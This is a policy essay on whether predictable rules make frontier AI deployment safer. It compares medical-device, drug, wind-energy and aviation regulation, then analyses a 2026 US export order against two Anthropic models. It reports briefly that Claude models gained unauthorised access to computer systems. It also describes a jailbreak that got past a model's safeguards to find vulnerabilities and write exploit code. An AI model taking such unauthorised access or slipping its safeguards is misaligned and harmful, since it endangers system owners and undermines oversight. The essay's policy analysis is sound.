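People who defend predictable rules tend to move between a weak claim, that predictability makes deployment safer, and a strong claim, that safe deployment is impossible without it. Sexton's statement that an unpredictable approach "will fail" is close to the strong claim, but most of the arguments above support only the weak one. Those arguments are about incentives that make companies somewhat slower, quieter or more political, and a determined company can resist such incentives. For example, Anthropic took its six-week delay on its own initiative.

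The record so far is some evidence against the strong claim that safe deployment depends on predictable rules. Companies have been releasing frontier models for years under unsettled rules, and in August 2026 Sexton still described the catastrophic harms as theoretical. Smaller failures have occurred. Anthropic reported in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, but nobody has shown that unpredictable rules caused such failures.

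A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, though. Suppose each release of a powerful model carried a 2% chance of disaster. The chance of 30 releases without a disaster would be 0.98^30, or about 55%, so even a process this dangerous would produce a clean record more often than not. Newer models are also more capable than those in the record, so the record is even weaker evidence of their safety.

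The strong claim is more plausible if it covers only the most dangerous future models, especially those whose developers publish the weights. Just Security points out that no one can withdraw published weights, so a government that works out its rule after the release is too late. But this shows only that someone must be able to stop a release beforehand, and an official with complete discretion and good judgment could do that without a predictable rule. Just Security complains that the US had failed to regulate the most powerful systems at all, but a government could fix that with rules that were hard to predict.

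Each claim would need a different test. To test the weak claim, researchers could follow the same developers before and after a rule becomes clear, and check whether they start safety work earlier, report more flaws and block fewer harmless requests. If the developers behaved no better once they knew the rule, that would be evidence against the weak claim.

The strong claim, that safe deployment requires predictable rules, is easier to refute than to prove. One model with clearly dangerous abilities would refute it if its developer released it under improvised rules and independent testers found over several years that its safeguards held. Evidence for the claim would have to come from accidents. Investigators might trace a serious accident to a safeguard that a company had postponed until the rules were settled, or to a flaw that an engineer had been afraid to report. Even several such cases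 would show only that unpredictable rules can cause disasters, since other companies might have deployed similar models safely under the same rules.

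## What has regulatory uncertainty done in other industries?

Researchers have studied uncertain rules for much longer in medicine and energy than in AI. Most have measured how quickly products reached the market or how much companies invested, because those figures are fairly easy to collect. Few have measured whether the products were safe, and the results of the best-known study to do so are awkward for people who favour predictable rules.

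### Medical devices before and after guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a high-risk medical device, such as a pacemaker or an artificial heart valve, before anyone can sell it. The agency sorts these devices into narrow categories. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval in a new category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than later entrants.

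An earlier version of the study, in Stern's 2014 thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, covers 847 devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007, across 249 categories. Among drugs, by contrast, the first to enter a market had a slight advantage. Drug trials follow a standard form, while evidence for a device can come from many kinds of study, and companies often do not know which kind the FDA will accept. Stern repeats the story of Acorn Cardiovascular, which in 2002 thought it was close to approval for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

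Stern used heart devices to test whether first entrants wait longer because their technology is new and reviewers need time to understand it. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator in 1984, and from 1997 it put some redesigned models into new categories, although it already knew how defibrillators worked. Across several types of heart device, the first one in a new category took five to seven months longer to get approved, even when the FDA had approved the same basic technology before. Whether the technology itself was new made no detectable difference, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a delay of several months.

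Stern then looked at what happened when the FDA published guidance on how it would judge a type of device. The FDA published its guidance for drug-coated stents in 2008, after it had received applications for five of them and approved four. The table shows the average approval times in months.

| Device | Before guidance | After guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-coated stents | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Other stents inside blood vessels | 13.5 | 8.0 |
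| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Catheters for treating irregular heartbeat | 14.3 | 9.4 |

These are raw averages, and approvals might have sped up anyway as reviewers gained experience. Stern therefore matched the devices with similar ones that never received guidance, and estimated that guidance saved 6.1 months, or about 41% of the approval time.

I would trust the direction of this result more than its size. Only 15 of the 64 applications in the table came after guidance. The FDA also chose which devices to write guidance for, and matching can correct for that only to the extent that the data include its reasons. Some slow reviews may also be missing from the "after" column. Stern ended the main sample in 2007 because, among recent applications, only the fastest approvals would appear in the data, and all 15 applications that followed guidance came after that cutoff.

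In this case guidance made the rule more predictable, because companies could learn from it what evidence to send and how the FDA would assess it. The study measured speed, and Stern says it does not weigh speed against safety. Approvals could have become faster because companies sent better evidence or because reviewers asked fewer questions, and those would have very different effects on patients.

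Stern also found that small private companies made up a smaller share of the first entrants to a new category than of the followers. The shares were 17% and 23% by the broadest of three definitions, and 7% and 14% by the strictest.

The samples behind these figures are small and the differences are weakly significant at best, but the pattern fits the idea that uncertain requirements are harder on companies that cannot afford to wait. In Europe, where companies complain of similar delays, *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that the evidence for an effect on innovation was largely self-reported until 2026. It describes two newer contributions, an economic model and a survey of manufacturers, but the survey is also self-reported.

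*Regulating the Innovators* did measure safety. Rogers linked FDA records to patents and insurance claims and found that severe adverse events did not increase after the FDA deregulated some types of medical device. They fell for mature technologies and where companies faced more legal liability. But the deregulation changed how strict the rules were, not how well companies could foresee them.

### A predictable clock for drug reviews

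In 1992 Congress arranged for drug companies to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency would decide on nine in ten new drugs by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard ones, and Congress cut the latter to 10 months in 1997. The FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets. Companies could now predict when the agency would decide on a drug, but not whether it would approve it.

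The average FDA drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). The article also summarises a 2008 study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which found that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis over a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first checked whether the deadlines had affected the timing of FDA decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, it had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no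 such peak before the 1992 law.

They then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. For the drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. If, hypothetically, 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 12% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would be. Companies were also somewhat more likely to discontinue a dosage form of those drugs, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

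Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens late in the review, when officials are settling the label and the plan for managing risks and have to cut the discussion short. Alternatively, difficult drugs may take longer to review, so more of them are still under review when the deadline arrives. The researchers controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. They also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved after a similar time in the years before deadlines existed, and report that the results held up. This comparison is a good check, although medicine and safety monitoring changed a lot between the two periods.

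FDA officials disputed the 2008 study in a letter to the journal. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli then challenged the 2012 paper in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say its data contain several clear errors and that it omits obvious confounding variables. After correcting the data and adding those variables, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

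Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's letter, so they were defending the agency's record as well as a statistical point. But the FDA is in a good position to know when it approved a drug, and safety withdrawals are rare enough that a few misdated approvals could change the result. I would not rely on the odds ratio of 6.92, and the 3.27 is also in doubt.

Other evidence supports the general worry about rushing. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that drug agencies around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at those times had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The American Economic Association's summary of the published version puts December's share of US approvals at 15%, about twice that of an average month.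 The explanation that hard cases take longest is less convincing here, because difficult drugs have no obvious reason to be ready just before Christmas.

These studies suggest that predictability doesn't necessarily make approval safer. They measured safety under predictable deadlines, and any effect the deadlines had was probably bad. But none of the studies shows that the deadlines did harm overall. Patients also got effective drugs sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that this benefit could outweigh the harm. The studies also test only what happens when an agency must decide by a fixed date and faces consequences for being late. They don't compare clear rules with vague ones.

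### The wind tax credit that kept lapsing

From 1992 the US government gave the owners of wind farms a tax credit for each kilowatt-hour they generated in their first ten years. The credit first expired in 1999. Over the next seven years Congress renewed it five times, for only a year or two at a time and usually after it had lapsed. Construction boomed when the credit was renewed and collapsed when it lapsed. *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment* (Barradale, 2010) disputes the conclusion many people in the industry drew from this, that wind power could not survive without the subsidy.

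An earlier version of the paper, *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment*, sets out the argument. Most developers sold their power to a utility under a contract of about 20 years, and lenders rarely financed a wind farm without one. Suppose wind power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to produce, the credit is worth 2 cents, and the utility values the power at 5 cents or more.

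| The tax credit | Lowest price the developer can accept | Price the utility holds out for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to continue | 3 cents | 3 cents | Contract at 3 cents |
| Gone for good | 5 cents | 5 cents | Contract at 5 cents |
| In doubt | 5 cents | 3 cents | No contract |

When the credit is in doubt, lenders assume that Congress will not renew it, so the developer needs 5 cents. The utility does better by waiting, because if it agrees to 5 cents and Congress does renew the credit, the developer will keep the difference. Under these assumptions, the two sides would build the wind farm with or without the credit, and only uncertainty about its renewal stops them.

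The theory of investment under uncertainty already explains why a single company might wait. Barradale adds that uncertainty can also stop two companies from agreeing on how to share a cost. The companies could have written a contract with two prices, one that applied with the credit and one without it. According to Barradale, utilities avoided this partly because they did not want Congress or their regulators to learn what they would do without the credit.

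The evidence for this account is suggestive. In early 2005, when the credit's renewal was uncertain, one utility asked bidders for two prices, and a representative told Barradale that the prices differed by exactly the value of the credit. Barradale also surveyed people who had attended wind energy conferences. On average, they thought a third of US projects would go ahead if the credit disappeared for good, and fewer than one in ten thought none would. Developers estimated that 42% of their own projects would survive. But only 8–9% of those invited answered a typical question, and people in an industry may be poor judges of how it would do without its main subsidy.

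If only a third of projects would go ahead without the credit, the money itself also mattered a great deal. Metcalf (2010), in *Investment in Energy Infrastructure and the Tax Code*, found that wind investment responds strongly to tax policy and estimated that a 10% rise in the overall cost of capital, taxes included, cuts investment by 10–20%. The collapse in the bad years was therefore probably due partly to the possible loss of the subsidy and partly to uncertainty about whether it was lost.

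Developers could count on the credit for ten years once a wind farm was running, but when planning a new one they could not foresee whether the credit would still exist. Barradale and Metcalf both measured investment, and the credit was not a safety rule.

### Policy uncertainty across the whole economy

In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), Baker, Bloom and Davis looked for the same effect in all industries. They built an index by counting articles in ten large US newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation", "Congress" or "Federal Reserve". To check the count, they had people read about 12,000 articles.

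They then found that when the index rose, investment fell further and share prices became more volatile at companies that depend more on government spending. In a separate analysis of the whole US economy, a rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 preceded a fall in investment of about 6%.

The comparison between companies is more convincing than the national figure, because a recession can both increase newspaper coverage of uncertainty and make companies cut investment, without either causing the other. Even the company comparison is only distantly related to AI safety, because the index combines uncertainty about rules with uncertainty about taxes, wars and budget disputes. It also does not separate doubts about what a rule says from doubts about how officials will apply it or how long it will last. Baker, Bloom and Davis did not measure safety, so their results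 do not show whether a company that cuts investment during uncertain times cuts its riskiest project or its safety team.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

US aircraft certification was about as settled as a safety regime can be. When Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX, an update of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1960s, it knew the rules, who would apply them and roughly how long certification would take. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, as the law allowed. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

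In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because the single sensor it relied on gave a wrong reading. The US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) describes how this got through certification. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a failure and respond within seconds, although it left MCAS out of their manuals.

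Predictable rules played some part in this. Boeing knew that if the MAX seemed too different from older 737s, the FAA would require pilots to train in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that happened. The company therefore had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. In 2021 it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training.

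A vaguer rule might have made Boeing more cautious, but it could just as well have given the company more room to argue. The more direct failures were that the FAA relied on information from a company with a reason to withhold it, and that no independent party tested what would happen when the sensor failed. Even a regulator that publishes every requirement and meets every deadline can approve a dangerous product if it does not find out what the product does.

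This case has the clearest evidence about safety of any here, but it is only one case, and people remember it because it went wrong. The same system certified many aircraft with excellent records, and flying on large airliners is extremely safe. The crashes show that a predictable process is not enough for safety, but not whether aviation would be safer or more dangerous without one.

The decision to ground the aircraft was much less predictable than the decision to certify it. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and Europe and many other countries followed. The FAA at first said it had no basis for doing so, then grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019. It lifted the order 20 months later, and only then did the MAX return to service in the US.

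### How far the findings carry over to AI

Stern's result applies best to AI where developers, like device makers, do not know what evidence a regulator will accept. A published test for hacking ability would probably shorten reviews of frontier models for the same reason that guidance shortened reviews of stents. But the pace of AI development makes such guidance harder to write. The FDA published its guidance on drug-coated stents about six years after it received the first application, when it had already judged several similar products. Six years ago, no public AI model could do most of what now worries regulators. An AI agency would have to write its guidance after seeing far fewer examples, and would be more likely to get it wrong.

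Frontier models may be easier to test than medical devices in one respect. A pacemaker and a breast implant need entirely different trials, but an agency can give the same hacking test to models from every developer. It can also repeat the test on each new version, as long as the test stays hard enough to be informative.

Regulatory uncertainty probably affects investment in AI in the same direction. Just as companies failed to agree on wind contracts while Congress was undecided, an AI developer and its customers could put off deciding who will pay for an outside audit that a pending law may require. But AI companies have less reason to wait, because they are racing one another in a way that utilities with 20-year contracts were not. The wind studies also don't show whether a developer would delay the model or only the safeguards.

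The drug deadlines may be the closest comparison for a government that reviews models before release. Officials with a fixed deadline, such as the 30-day window for federal review of frontier models, could also rush hard cases. The risk is greatest if the agency faces consequences for missing the deadline but not for approving a bad model. It should be smaller if officials can extend the review when they find a problem, though developers would then be less sure of their launch dates.

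AI also differs in how failures spread. Doctors usually adopt a new drug gradually, so a regulator has some chance to notice a rare side effect while few people are taking it. A company can give a new model to millions of people in a day. Unlike drugs, models also have attackers searching for ways to make them fail. Anyone who finds a jailbreak can post it online, and it will work on every copy until the developer fixes it.

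If a flaw seriously harms one user in 100,000 and investigators need ten cases to recognise the pattern, a drug that gains 50,000 patients a month would take 20 months to produce those cases. A model with 50 million users could produce 500 before anyone had compared the first ten. Missing the flaw in review therefore leads to much more harm with the model than with the drug, even if reviewers are equally careful with both.

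However, developers can often repair a model faster than a manufacturer can repair an aircraft. Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks, while the MAX stayed grounded for 20 months. Faster repair makes a mistaken approval less serious for AI if the developer controls every copy and someone notices the problem quickly, but it doesn't offer this protection once the developer has published the model's weights.

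Researchers could measure safety directly for AI, as they did for drugs. *The Regulation of Medical AI* (Stern, 2022) already uses adverse events and recalls to describe the safety of medical devices that contain AI. The incident reports that some states now require from frontier developers could serve the same purpose, but only if companies count incidents the same way. Otherwise, a state with clear reporting rules might appear to have more dangerous models because its developers report more.

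## What happened when the US government forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026?

The US government's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 is AI's closest parallel to the grounding of the 737 MAX. Aviation authorities grounded the MAX after two fatal crashes, using a power they had long held. The Commerce Department acted three days after the models' release, over a flaw that had caused no known harm, and used export law in a way nobody had tried before.

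### From launch to recall and back

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing. The programme lets selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to defend their software.

Officials were already nervous about who had access to those models. In *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction for Fortune magazine, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that the administration approved 111 organisations to use an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

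On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned on a call with White House officials about something else that his researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day and added that he worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

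One US official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The models were still up at 5:21 p.m., when Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either one. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had disabled both for everyone.

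Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but the talks had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. The first relief came on June 26, when Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) explains that the letter removed the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter did not mention Fable 5. The Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree to its return, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the outcome "unpredictable" even though other agencies had decided the model was safe.

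Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In return, Anthropic promised to watch for and deal with security problems, report malicious use to the government, and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers got Fable 5 back on July 1. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when its remaining Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

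### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Everyone except citizens and permanent residents counts as a foreigner. Lutnick's order therefore covered a customer in Paris, a French student in Boston and many of Anthropic's engineers.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people can register for an AI service with little more than an email address and disguise their location with cheap software, and that an American could pass the model's answers to a foreigner. If Anthropic had improvised a check that caught 99% of 100 million foreign users, a million would still have got through. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations,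 according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that business customers could also break the rule if a foreign employee or contractor used software that automatically passes requests to the model.

Officials probably wanted a complete shutdown anyway. Transformer argues that they knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models, and according to Anthropic's source, the 1 p.m. demand was to take them down altogether. Reddie suggests that shutting out all users may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. The case for a complete shutdown was weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic already knew which organisations were using it. Two weeks later, the government listed approved organisations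 and exempted their foreign employees, a solution it could have used on the first day.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards were supposed to block. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who denies that it refused to resolve the issue.

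Anthropic says the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

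Much of the evidence comes from one side or the other:

| Claim | Who makes it | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models can find the same flaws | Anthropic | The security executive Katie Moussouris called the findings normal defensive work, after Anthropic shared the Amazon report |
| The new classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time | Anthropic alone | |
| CAISI agrees that both the old and new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic alone | Commerce, CAISI's parent department, did lift the controls |
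| The government approved Fable 5 before its release | Anthropic and people close to it | One of them says only that officials did not object |
| Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model | Sacks and unnamed sources | The models did stay up after the 1 p.m. call |

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. But a determined attacker might still have got something worse from Fable 5 with the same technique. Anthropic says its classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the technique got through only this margin. Outside experts could check this by trying the technique on more dangerous tasks. On July 23, Rasser wrote that the technical details were still unclear, as was whether any third party had validated them.

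CAISI reportedly thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with its own department's order banning the model. One possible explanation is that CAISI reached that view after June 12, since Anthropic does not say when it did. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI.

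Officials also gave several reasons for the order, and each implied a different way to end it. If the problem was the jailbreak, Anthropic could fix it. But an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, which might take a few weeks, and Anthropic could do little about that except wait. Lutnick gave a third reason in his letter, the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, which would call for vetting users more carefully. A company trying to get its model back online needs to know which of these problems to solve.

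### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, using what officials call an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

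Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the most detailed criticism of the order. The regulation Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. Lutnick also did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

A deeper problem is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, without ever seeing the model's code or weights. The Commerce bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service that the export regulations do not cover.

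Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a release either.

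Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority "plausible". The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself count as an export. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify banning every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, so the legal argument depends on the dispute over the jailbreak. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

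The government has a stronger case over Anthropic's own foreign employees, at least those who work directly with the weights. Both analyses treat the weights as the part of a model that most clearly counts as technology.

On June 18, a bipartisan group of four members of Congress, including Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for controls on emerging technology, whether it had evaluated other companies' models against the same standard, and what criteria it would use to restore access. Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that this kind of letter did not need one.

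No court has ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company whose platform was built on Fable 5, sued the government on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore use the same legal theory again, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no more guidance than Anthropic did on whether it is legal.

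### Was the order retaliation?

Many people suspected that the order stemmed from an older dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, banned defence contractors from doing business with it, and designated it a supply chain risk, a label the government had never before given an American business.

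Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because Hegseth had invoked two separate laws, whose differences are explained in a court brief by Anthropic (2026). In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation made under a military procurement law, and in August the judge ruled against the government again. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record justifying its actions as "slim". In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal.

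The company did worse in Washington, where it challenged the supply-chain risk label under a broader law on government purchasing. In April the federal appeals court there accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" but left the label in place while it heard the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On September 25 the court upheld the label, with one judge dissenting. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision and that Anthropic was weighing its options.

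The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, makes a good argument for the label in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that a supplier able to withhold critical technology creates a risk for the military even if it doesn't intend sabotage. This may be a sound reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it has no bearing on whether the public can safely use Fable 5.

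Hegseth encouraged the suspicion of retaliation by celebrating the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Rozenshtein also notes that the government reportedly did not plan to restrict models with comparable hacking abilities. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated", and another official said that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos.

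The events look more like a real security worry, made worse by distrust, than a plan to punish Anthropic. The NSA already wanted controls before Amazon found the jailbreak. Amazon, which gave the warning, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from its ruin. Bessent and Lutnick then helped calm the dispute, and the models were back online within three weeks. But distrust may explain why officials chose such a drastic remedy.

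### The order against Fuller's requirements

The order fails Fuller's requirement of generality because it named two models from one company and applied no test that officials had published beforehand. An anonymous official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, but developers cannot safely rely on such a remark as a general rule. Another Axios source called the result a "de-facto licensing regime", meaning that developers need the government's consent to release a model although no law requires it.

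It also fell short on publicity. Lutnick sent the letter privately, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg published it four days later. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post on June 18 that the government had still given no official explanation.

The order did satisfy prospectivity, the requirement that rules apply only to future conduct. Lutnick required a licence from June 12 and did not penalise Anthropic for the three days when foreigners had used the models lawfully. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 had no time to adjust, but that is a complaint about notice rather than prospectivity.

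The order was only partly clear. Anthropic knew which models and people it covered, and could work out how to comply within hours. But Anthropic could not tell from the letter what the specific security concern was, and six days later the lawmakers were still asking what would get the order lifted.

The government also acted inconsistently. Officials wanted Anthropic to repair the model, but the order barred the company's foreign researchers from using it. Rozenshtein points out that the repair could require some of those researchers. If Anthropic is right that the government approved the release, officials also reversed that decision within three days.

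Anthropic complied with the order in less than five hours by turning the models off, so R Street overstates the problem when it says that the rule on deemed exports made compliance "completely impossible". But Anthropic could not obey the order while still serving Americans. Officials also reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, and that demand would fail Fuller's requirement that people be able to comply with the rules. Anthropic and many outside experts think no developer can currently build such safeguards.

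The licence requirement was not constant. Anthropic needed no licence on June 11, but on June 12 it needed one for every foreign user. From June 26 it needed none for selected Mythos 5 partners, and from June 30 it needed none at all. The later changes were welcome, but nobody could have planned a product around them.

The law is unsettled, so it is unclear whether the order followed the announced rules. If Harvard Law Review is right about deemed exports, officials went beyond the rules they claimed to be applying, but if Kessler is right, they used an existing power in the usual way. In either case, officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" an executive order that was a week old when Fable 5 came out and only told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme.

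### The case for acting fast

The best defence of the order is that officials could not know on Friday whether the jailbreak was minor, and waiting could have been much worse than overreacting, because a government can restore access to a model in a day but cannot undo a successful attack on a bank. A credible source had told them that the public could use some of the most powerful hacking abilities in any model. Drafting a regulation would have taken far too long, and the "is informed" letter exists for cases where the ordinary process is too slow.

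Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shutdown costs $50 million a day and officials see a 2% chance that leaving the model up for another week will lead to an attack costing $20 billion. The expected loss from the attack is $400 million and a week's shutdown costs $350 million, so they should shut the model down. If they put the chance at 0.1% after three days of testing, the expected loss falls to $20 million a week, and they should restore access. The defence therefore works well for an emergency stop on June 12, but keeping the models offline until the end of the month would need fresh evidence that the danger was still high.

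Urgency does not explain the secrecy either. If officials had Amazon's report, they could have sent it to Anthropic during the 1 p.m. call. A company can fix a problem sooner if it knows what the problem is. Rasser argues that the lack of a trusted process was a failure even if the government's technical case was sound and its motives were good.

The blog post *The Once and Future Fable 2* argues that the episode was useful because nobody can now dismiss a proposal to take down a dangerous model by saying that the government would never do it. It also warns that a government with no plan may act in a "haphazard, deeply destructive way", and urges people to work out good procedures before the next emergency.

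On the day of the order, Anthropic called for the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had proposed a similar power, with third-party assessment of the risks and protection against political favouritism. Such a power would have let officials act on June 12 if they could justify doing so.

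Kessler told the House committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security, though he expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases. For now, he pointed developers to the voluntary scheme in the June executive order. He said companies that did not follow it now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

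## Has the voluntary federal review made model releases more predictable?

The voluntary scheme that Kessler recommended comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. It lets developers have the government test their most capable models before release. By autumn, OpenAI seemed able to plan its launches around the review. Smaller developers, business customers and the public were in a worse position because the government has kept the rules secret.

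### From repeal to testing by agreement

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to share their safety test results with the government, including whether users could get past a model's safeguards. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Republicans and the industry thought Biden had overreached by basing this duty on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Developers had known roughly what to expect under Biden's order, since it required them to report results but not to wait for permission.

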